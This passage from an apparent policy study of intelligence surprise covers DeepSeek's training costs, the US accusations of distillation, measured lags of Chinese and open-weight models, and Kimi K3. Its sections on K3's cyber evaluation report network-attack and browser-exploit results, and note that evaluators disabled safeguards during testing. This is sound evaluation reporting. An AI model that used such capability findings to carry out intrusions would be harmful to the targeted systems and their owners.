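| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

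The figure covers only V3's final training run, and DeepSeek said in the same paragraph that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes the cost of R1 and of the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability.

DeepSeek's real spending was far higher, though nobody outside the company knows the total. Mok reports that it bought 10,000 A100 chips, which would have cost close to $80 million, and cites unnamed experts who told Reuters that it could have invested more than $1 billion in chips. Some other estimates are unreliable, such as Mok's claim that the company also bought 50,000 H800s for $50 million, which works out to $1,000 a chip, an eighth of the price of the older A100.

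American companies have never published comparable figures. Just Security points out that executives who mention hundreds of millions of dollars are probably including hardware, staff and research. The fairest comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. SemiAnalysis says that if Anthropic needed only that much, it would not be raising billions from Google and Amazon.

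The cost of the final run alone is still useful for estimating diffusion. The first company to find a cheap method must pay for all the failed experiments, but once it publishes the method, the next company can skip many of them and spend an amount closer to the cost of the final run.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

By the 6 × N × D rule for training compute, with N as the 37 billion parameters in use and D as 14.8 trillion tokens, V3's pre-training took about

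6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing this total by the chip-hours DeepSeek reported gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. That is well within an H800's capacity, so the reported hours are believable.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3, without disclosing its training compute. Outside estimates are usually around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times V3's figure. A sixfold reduction over 21 months is equivalent to a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 each year. If GPT-4 used only 10^25 FLOP, the yearly factor falls to 1.9.

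Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a model to a given level fell about threefold each year. A planner who applied that rate to GPT-4 would have expected a model of its level to need 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2024, slightly less than DeepSeek used. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months. The planner could therefore have concluded that anyone with about two thousand good chips and a skilled team could soon match GPT-4's abilities, and then listed who had both.

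This calculation understates DeepSeek's achievement, because V3 was better than GPT-4. In DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-4o, from May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, V3 was ahead of both in mathematics, behind both in factual knowledge in English, and slightly behind Claude in software engineering. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. In Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he estimates that the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, and that a model three to four times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore due at about that time. If Sonnet cost $30 million, such a model would cost $7.5 million to $10 million. V3 cost less than that, but Amodei considered it weaker than Sonnet. According to BGR, he called V3's cost "totally normal".

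Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter chip controls. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the AI site Hugging Face, objects that he judged V3 against a newer version of Sonnet than he implied. If this is right and V3 fully matched the original Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier, costs would have fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This is faster than Amodei's trend but well within the range of 2 to 50 that Epoch AI later gave for training efficiency. DeepSeek's engineering was very good, but some company was going to produce a model like V3 at about this time.

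### The shock

DeepSeek published its cost figure in December, and the market reacted on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell by 17 or 18 per cent. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, a separate concern from whether China had caught up. The shares rose about 9 per cent the next day, and some analysts argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it and buy more chips.

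President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" and "very much a positive development", because companies might now get the same results for less money. The US Navy told its members not to use the company's products in any capacity, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*. Mok thought the political response was subdued compared with the market's.

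Many people called DeepSeek's releases a Sputnik moment. CSIS rejects the comparison because the Soviet satellite owed little to the United States, while DeepSeek relied on American chips and research. Another difference is that estimates warned of a Soviet satellite before Sputnik, while no comparable estimate about DeepSeek has become public.

### Who was surprised

Langan Riekhof and Lin conclude that R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. In their view the information was available in papers, patents and commercial activity, and officials missed it because they did not talk often enough to people in universities and industry. They also argue that those who watched China failed to imagine that its engineers might take a different route.

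The part about policymakers is well supported. The Cipher Brief reports that senior figures in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The part about researchers rests on a single discussion among Stanford faculty in February 2025, after the outcome was known, and other accounts contradict it. The Cipher Brief includes many leading American AI developers among the surprised, and Mulligan called the episode a "jarring moment" for OpenAI and its competitors as well as for the government.

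These accounts are consistent if the groups were surprised by different things. SemiAnalysis was not surprised that V3 needed less compute than GPT-4o, because methods had improved in the meantime. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people shocked by the price had "missed many of the previous steps". OpenAI had expected a competitor to catch up within months, but not a Chinese one. Many officials and investors seem to have misjudged both the price and the country. People who follow the field closely had a much better idea of how fast costs fall than of who would benefit, as one would expect given a published efficiency trend.

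More contact with researchers might have helped less than Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest, because OpenAI's staff did brief senior officials but held the same mistaken assumption. A specialist in Chinese technology who had read DeepSeek's V2 paper would have been more useful.

Intelligence agencies may have known more than the public record shows. The Cipher Brief infers from politicians' surprise that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research, but most of the agencies' work is classified, and politicians can be surprised after ignoring a warning. The Soviet bomb estimates stayed secret for decades. Until similar papers on DeepSeek are declassified, nobody outside government can say whether an analyst correctly anticipated its progress.

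### The distillation dispute

Another possible explanation for the low cost is that DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI began investigating whether it had, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, suggested that it had. If so, OpenAI had paid part of the cost of developing DeepSeek's abilities, much as espionage saved the Soviet Union part of the cost of developing its first atomic bomb.

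The accusations became more detailed in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000, less than 1 per cent, and included reasoning tasks and requests for Claude to grade answers, which a developer can use to train its own model. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and did not say which DeepSeek models had benefited. The same month, OpenAI wrote to a House committee about what it called ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026).

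On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models in a memorandum to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He named no companies. In June Anthropic made a similar complaint about Alibaba to the Senate.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory, AA26-251A. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The table draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*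 and Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Twelve versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Eighteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Improving its Qwen models at customer service and multi-step tasks |
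| MiniMax | Several Claude and Gemini models | Training M2 |
| StepFun | Several Claude and GPT-5 models | Improving Step 4 at coding and multi-step tasks |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it left out the true cost of distilled data. But most of the American models that they say DeepSeek used did not yet exist when R1, one of the models that caused the shock, came out on 20 January 2025.

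| American model named in the case against DeepSeek | Public release |
|---|---|
| Several versions of GPT-4 | From March 2023 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | From March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Only four of the twelve models, all versions of GPT-4, could have contributed to V3 or R1 as first released, and some of those four may have come out too late. The agencies may have meant later editions of DeepSeek's models with the same name, since DeepSeek kept updating V3 and released V3.1 in August 2025, according to ITPro. But Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* reports that the agencies dated the campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, and three of the models on their list came out after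 that.

DeepSeek's own account is limited too. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately use synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The statement concerns pre-training, but a developer who wanted to distil a rival's model would gain more by doing so in post-training, where a small amount of good data can make a large difference.

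DeepSeek may well have distilled GPT-4 before January 2025, but the public evidence does not show how much this helped. Distillation could hardly explain the low cost of pre-training, which made up over 95 per cent of the bill. The mixture of experts and the low-precision arithmetic explain that low cost well. The agencies also confuse DeepSeek's costs with OpenAI's when they object to the $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek would have paid little for GPT-4's outputs, and the large expense was OpenAI's in building the model.

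China rejected the advisory the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the spokesperson said that the charges had no basis in fact or law, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that American companies had distilled Chinese models on a large scale. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the Foreign Ministry's reply did not address the claims about individual companies. Some American companies were also uneasy about the campaign. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others had signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse a normal development method with taking data without permission. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models, while Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to cheaper Chinese models.

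Anthropic argues that people who don't know about distillation will mistake copied progress for proof that chip controls have failed. That is a fair caution about Chinese results from 2025 and 2026, but it applies less to V3, whose training methods are public and whose compute was in line with the trend. Honest and dishonest methods both let a rival gain an ability sooner, so the difference between them matters less for estimating when that will happen than for predicting what happens next. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China's companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. This would follow only if distillation were all they did, and V3's design is good evidence that they did more.

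Fixed expectations fit this case best. Officials, investors and even OpenAI's staff assumed that an American company would be the first to catch up or that frontier models required the best chips, although V2 and the published trend in efficiency gave them reason to doubt this. The evidence is weaker than the dated estimates of the Soviet bomb because it comes mostly from what people said afterwards. A wrong indicator fits almost as well, because access to advanced chips was a poor measure of what Chinese engineers could do, but better measures were in print and specialists understood them. Divided information, which is close to Langan Riekhof and Lin's own explanation, accounts for some of the officials' surprise but not OpenAI's, and the separate pieces were public. Noise probably made DeepSeek harder to pick out among China's many AI companies. Concealment mattered little before the release,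 since DeepSeek published its methods and any secret distillation would have hidden only part of how it built its models. Warning without response partly fits, because OpenAI gave senior officials the right date but not the right country, and there is no public sign that they prepared for either. Nothing public points to reluctance to warn, but the drafts and dissents that could reveal it would be classified.

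## Kimi K3, July 2026

Eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1, two government bodies were measuring how far other developers trailed the best American AI companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, compared Chinese models with American ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones. Many people were still surprised when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, even though officials had already published figures for the lag.

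### How CAISI arrived at eight months

Models are hard to compare when they have taken different tests. CAISI adapted a method from school examinations called item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. The probability p that a model completes a task depends on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

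CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best reproduced the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Because the estimates account for task difficulty, CAISI can place two models on one scale even if they took somewhat different tests. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

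CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier, performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of completing, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two were private, which made it hard for developers to train for those two. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three sets of competition mathematics, close to the best American results. But it scored 44 per cent on a private test of translating software between programming languages, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5, and 32 per cent on a set of hacking problems, compared with 71. The eight-month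 estimate is therefore an average across fields, including some where DeepSeek had nearly caught up and some where it was far behind.

Britain's AISI measured the gap only for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July shortly after K3's launch, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June. GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on long attacks against simulated networks it matched one from almost seven months earlier. AISI was less confident in the network result because it tested fewer networks than tasks.

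AISI described the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers had equally capable models without safeguards. It cautioned that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps in hacking ability seen in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The release and the forecasts it beat

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, placing it third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only three points separated the top three, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 came first in a ranking of models at building web pages and other software interfaces. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledged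 that the model trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall and was noticeably worse to use.

Many observers had expected a Chinese company to take longer to approach the best American models. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among those who thought it would take another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested it might happen by the first quarter of 2027. Gordon doesn't quote either man or say when they made these forecasts.

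Both dates are close to February 2027, which is the result of adding CAISI's eight-month lag to the June 2026 release of Fable 5. There is no evidence that either man made this calculation, but others do seem to have relied on the lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and mentions CAISI's figure as an example.

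Shorter estimates were available. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, and in May put it at four. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months. On 4 June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have hacking abilities like those of Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Later that month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users.

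Governments also knew which company to watch. In December 2025 CAISI had found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, and noted that more Chinese companies were reaching that level. As far as the public record shows, officials had no comparable information about DeepSeek before R1. Investors were calmer too. Nvidia's shares were down 1.2 per cent early the next afternoon, compared with a fall of 17 or 18 per cent in one day after R1.

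### What K3 could do as a hacker

The two institutes tested K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models had completed it in six and seven.

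The other test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

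These results are preliminary. The institutes estimated K3's overall hacking ability from the browser test alone, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. The simulated network also had no defenders. The comparison may understate how useful K3 was to a criminal, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to find out what they could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

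Even so, the gap was large, which makes it hard to accept that the American lead has vanished. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had cut the gap to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His estimate is defensible for designing web pages, but not for breaking into networks.

### Wrong, overtaken or misread

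CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap was probably sound for the model it tested, V4 Pro. CAISI's tests were harder for developers to prepare for specifically than most, and V4 Pro did worst on the ones it was least likely to have seen. But the estimate was less exact than it looks. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's K2.6, released in April, at 151.6 on its index of general ability, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, then eight months old, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6. Some of the error probably shifts every model's score in the same direction, so the gap is less uncertain than the interval suggests. Even so, estimates of four months and eight could both be reasonable.

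K3 overtook V4 Pro, so the eight-month figure no longer described China's best model. It is harder to say how far the lag fell, because the July tests of K3 covered only hacking and gave no new result on CAISI's general scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a public closed model first reached its score on another index. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The eight months and the 95 days come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show how far the lag fell. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index that put K3 six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, longer than the four-month average Epoch AI had reported in May. The same score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. Mowshowitz also quotes Ethan Mollick,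 who thought K3 was roughly where one would expect.

The larger mistake was to use the lag as a forecast. An eight-month lag in May meant that a Chinese model had reached a level American models had passed the previous summer. Using it to predict when Chinese models would match the newest American abilities required assuming that the lag would stay the same, and there was little reason to think it would.

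A follower's lag changes abruptly because companies release models at intervals. The lag grows by a day for each day that the follower's best model stays the same while the leaders keep improving, and then a new release closes much of the gap at once. A government that measures the lag on the day of a release will get a smaller figure than one that measures it a month later, and neither figure includes the model the follower is still training. A different company may also move into second place, as Moonshot did.

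Amodei's and Musk's reported forecasts were too slow even on a strict reading. K3 only approached Fable 5, but Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, beat Fable 5's score on Raschka's measure. K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October, about four and a half months after Fable 5.

### Cheaper training and more training

K3 was better than its predecessors partly because Moonshot trained it more efficiently and partly because it was much larger. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters that uses 32 billion on each token. A year later, the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) described a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 104 billion on each token, and reported about 2.5 times better "scaling efficiency" than K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains scaling efficiency as how much a model improves for a given amount of compute.

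Several changes produced the gain, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains how they work. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. K3 instead keeps a running summary of fixed size in three-quarters of its attention layers, and in those layers the work only doubles. K3 also lets later layers of the network draw directly on the output of much earlier ones. Most models pass that output along layer by layer, which dilutes it.

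Moonshot also built on published research from its rival DeepSeek, which it did not have to repeat. K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention in its remaining attention layers and improves on DeepSeek V3's method of balancing work among experts. V3 adjusted its corrections step by step, while K3 calculates them directly from the spread of the experts' scores. This matters more when there are 896 experts to balance.

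The extra size accounts for at least as much of the improvement. By the 6 × N × D rule, training on the same amount of text would take 104/32, or about 3.3 times as much compute for K3 as for K2. Multiplying by the efficiency gain gives the growth in effective compute:

3.3 × 2.5 ≈ 8

On a logarithmic scale, 56 per cent of that growth came from more compute and 44 per cent from better methods. If Moonshot also used more text, the share from compute was higher.

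Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough figure for the whole run. It puts K2.5, from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If K2.5 kept K2's 32 billion active parameters, it trained on about 30 trillion tokens, and the same amount of text would have taken K3 to

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3.0 × 10^13) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate would put K3 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, whereas K2.5 was below it. The estimate relies on an assumed number of tokens, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Outsiders knew even less at launch, because Moonshot had not said how many parameters K3 used for each token. Mowshowitz guessed about 50 billion, half the true figure.

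An efficiency gain of a factor of 2.5 in the year between K2 and K3 is close to the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, and well below Epoch AI's later best guess of 10. The figure probably leaves out much of the benefit of post-training and of any distillation from American models. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of such distillation on a large scale. But the figure does not suggest that training suddenly became cheaper in 2026.

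Moonshot also did not progress unusually fast over the year as a whole. If the leaders' effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, as Astral Codex Ten estimated, they would make an eightfold gain in ten to eleven months, and Moonshot took twelve. The gain looked sudden because the company kept its models at about a trillion parameters from K2 to K2.6 and then nearly tripled their size. Mowshowitz doubts that it can do so again soon.

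The larger model also cost more to use. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, up from $4 for K2.6. Artificial Analysis found that an average task cost $0.94 with K3, only slightly less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and $0.04 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Some people saw K3 as another triumph of cheap Chinese AI, a description that fit V4 Pro better.

### The gap by December 2026

K3.1 Pro kept K3's basic design. Moonshot improved the model mainly by using much more compute for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In October it ranked second on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this the first time an open-weight model had come so close to the frontier.

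Open-weight models were further behind on hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) also estimated a gap of 6-7 months in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before Moonshot had released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

| Measurement | Follower | Ability tested | Lag |
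|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, at release of weights in July | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, at release of weights in November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
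| Raschka, at release of weights in December | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | General | 175 days |

Much of the difference comes from which abilities were tested. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits before releasing it, so the model's general lag is a poor guide to its hacking ability. K3, by contrast, may have been weak at hacking because American models often refuse such requests, which leaves developers fewer answers to distil.

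The choice of dates matters almost as much. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when customers could first use it, 64 when anyone could download it and 93 by 3 December, although the model did not change. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use. Laboratories may reach a score privately months before releasing a model, which would make the true lag longer.

Tests change too. Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 in July and the stronger K3.1 Pro at 55 in October, because it had revised its index in between. Raschka therefore used a separate index built for comparisons over time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging every model by one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects what models could do when it was designed.

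It is also unclear whether the gap is steadily closing. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag of the models Raschka mentions, but only by a week.

K3 was a milder surprise than R1 because governments already knew from measurements which companies to watch and roughly how far behind they were. A wrong indicator, the measured lag, best explains the surprise that remained. The lag could not fall until a follower released a better model, so it gave no notice of K3. CAISI had measured it carefully, and the fault was mostly in how others used it. Fixed expectations explain the surprise nearly as well, because people who took comfort in the figure assumed that the gap would hold. Noise contributed, since estimates ranged from three to twelve months and readers could choose a reassuring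 one. Concealment played a small part, since Moonshot did not at first disclose K3's active parameters, but its earlier models and their results were public. Divided information fits poorly because the main estimates were public too. Strait and the Five Eyes agencies spoke openly, which counts against reluctance to warn. Their statements could make this a case of warning without response, but the statements were about hacking, where K3 stayed well behind, and the public record does not show what their audiences did in the few weeks before the release.

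## Which explanations hold across the cases

The table shows the verdicts for all seven cases. "Strong" means that a cause accounts for a large part of the surprise, and "partial" that it contributed. "Absent" means that the evidence suggests it did not contribute, and "unknown" that the public record has too little evidence to tell.

| Case | Noise | Fixed expectations | Divided information | Reluctance to warn | Wrong indicator | Warning without response | Concealment |
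|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Absent | Strong | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Iraq's calutrons | Unknown | Strong | Unknown | Unknown | Partial | Absent | Strong |
| Efficiency estimates | Partial | Partial | Unknown | Absent | Strong | Absent | Partial |
| Forecasting tournaments | Partial | Strong | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Compute thresholds | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Strong | Partial | Absent |
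| DeepSeek | Partial | Strong | Partial | Unknown | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Kimi K3 | Partial | Strong | Absent | Absent | Strong | Unknown | Partial |

These marks are judgments, and the cases are few and not independent. For instance, the estimates of training efficiency also affect the judgments about compute thresholds and DeepSeek. Still, some of the differences between explanations are large. Fixed expectations were a strong cause in five of the seven cases, and reliance on a wrong indicator contributed to all seven. Noise, divided information and warning without response were never more than partial causes. No case was marked as showing reluctance to warn, but that cause is also the hardest to detect.

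### Wrong indicators and lost signals

Relying on the wrong indicator explains more of the failure than noise does in five of the six cases where the record allows a comparison. In the sixth, the forecasting tournaments, the two explain it equally well. Wohlstetter's account, in which true signals are hard to pick out among false ones, fits none of the seven cases well. For example, the Soviet estimators had few signals of any kind, and DeepSeek's V2 paper was publicly available to anyone who knew to read it.

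In all four cases, people went wrong by treating a measure of the present as a forecast. A narrower explanation, that people judged ability by inputs such as money, chips or plant size, fits only three: uranium ore before 1949, access to advanced chips before DeepSeek, and the FLOP figures in AI law. It does not fit the eight-month lag that people relied on before Kimi K3, because CAISI had measured ability directly.

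Forecasters can also rely on a bad measure because their expectations are fixed, as when analysts estimating the Soviet bomb program set aside the evidence of the calcium shipments. Compute thresholds are the clearest case where the indicator alone was at fault, because the drafters expected efficiency to improve and chose compute anyway.

### Concealment when methods are in print

Concealment mattered less in the AI cases. Spying explains a good part of the error about the Soviet bomb, and Iraq kept its calutrons secret until it lost a war, but nothing comparable happened with AI. Overlooked publications are a good explanation for the surprise at the two model releases, since DeepSeek and Moonshot had both described their earlier models in detail. They matter less for the thresholds, whose weakness anyone could work out from the published trend in efficiency.

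In the nuclear cases the followers hid their progress, but in the AI cases the leaders did most of the hiding. OpenAI, for example, disclosed little about how it built GPT-4. The Chinese followers published their designs, but they did so for commercial reasons and could stop.

### Trends that people knew and did not use

Arnold observes in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* that somebody has usually foreseen the outline of a great upheaval, but officials tend to lack specific warning of when and how it will happen, or the freedom to act on what they have heard. On this view, a government can be surprised by something its own experts expected.

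DeepSeek's low costs fit this description, since they were close to a published trend that many officials and investors did not use. Kimi K3 fits in part, because people were reassured by longer estimates of the lag when shorter ones were available. But no one could have predicted from the trend which company would catch up, so better communication would have removed only some of the surprise.

The misses in the tournaments were mostly failures of forecasting. The teams that discussed efficiency gains knew about the trend but expected it to slow, and no published trend pointed to Minerva's jump on MATH. The efficiency estimates gave officials no agreed trend. The Commission did receive advice about its threshold, so its inaction was a failure to respond.

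Officials can doubt an advance even after seeing proof of it. Arnold recounts that after the Soviet test of 1949, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Truman's adviser Sidney Souers, who had both seen the official estimates, at first refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended. Souers hoped that a reactor accident had produced the debris.

### A literature about attacks

ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes that three surprise attacks disproportionately shaped the study of intelligence failure: Pearl Harbor, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. In each, one enemy chose a target and a date and tried to hide them. Arnold argues that theories based on such cases may not explain revolutions and financial crises, which many people bring about without meaning to surprise anyone. In these events, analysts face less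 deception but have no single organisation to watch.

Cheaper training has the same difficulty. Suppose six companies each have a 5 per cent chance, every month, of releasing a model that matches the leader's. Over three months, any one of them has only a 14 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95^18 ≈ 60 per cent

An analyst who studied six companies separately could correctly judge each one unlikely to succeed and still be surprised when one did. Companies borrow one another's methods, so their chances are not independent, but it can still be likely that at least one will succeed. This may also explain why observers were better at predicting that some company would catch up than at predicting which one.

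Gradual change is also easy to overlook. Arnold cites Jervis's observation that people are less likely to notice new information when it conveys a small change. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 9 per cent a month, and no single month's fall would make an official rethink a policy. After 18 months the compute needed has fallen to about a fifth, and when a company then releases a model, outsiders discover all the progress at once.

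The older literature fits the release itself much better, because a single company decides when to publish and may keep the date secret. Fixed expectations are also a good explanation here, since they concern the observer and can exist without an enemy.

### The missile gap

All seven cases are surprises, so they can't show how often the same causes are present when analysts make other mistakes, or none. Jervis points out in *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017) that people rarely examine successes closely. If Iraq had turned out to have banned weapons in 2003, few would have cared that the intelligence agencies had been too certain. False alarms are a useful check because people investigate them nearly as much as surprises.

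After Sputnik, American agencies expected the Soviet Union to deploy intercontinental missiles quickly. The CIA's internal review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), traces their estimates. In December 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 missiles in service between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, and later they lowered even that. The 1960 projection was about 6 to 20 times the September 1961 estimate.

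The analysts knew a lot about the missile because they could monitor its test flights, but they could not see Soviet factories or most of the places where launchers might be. They had no firm evidence that the missile was deployed, but decided that it still might be. The tests had gone well and showed little sign that such a cumbersome missile would be hard to field in large numbers. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and press on with a better design.

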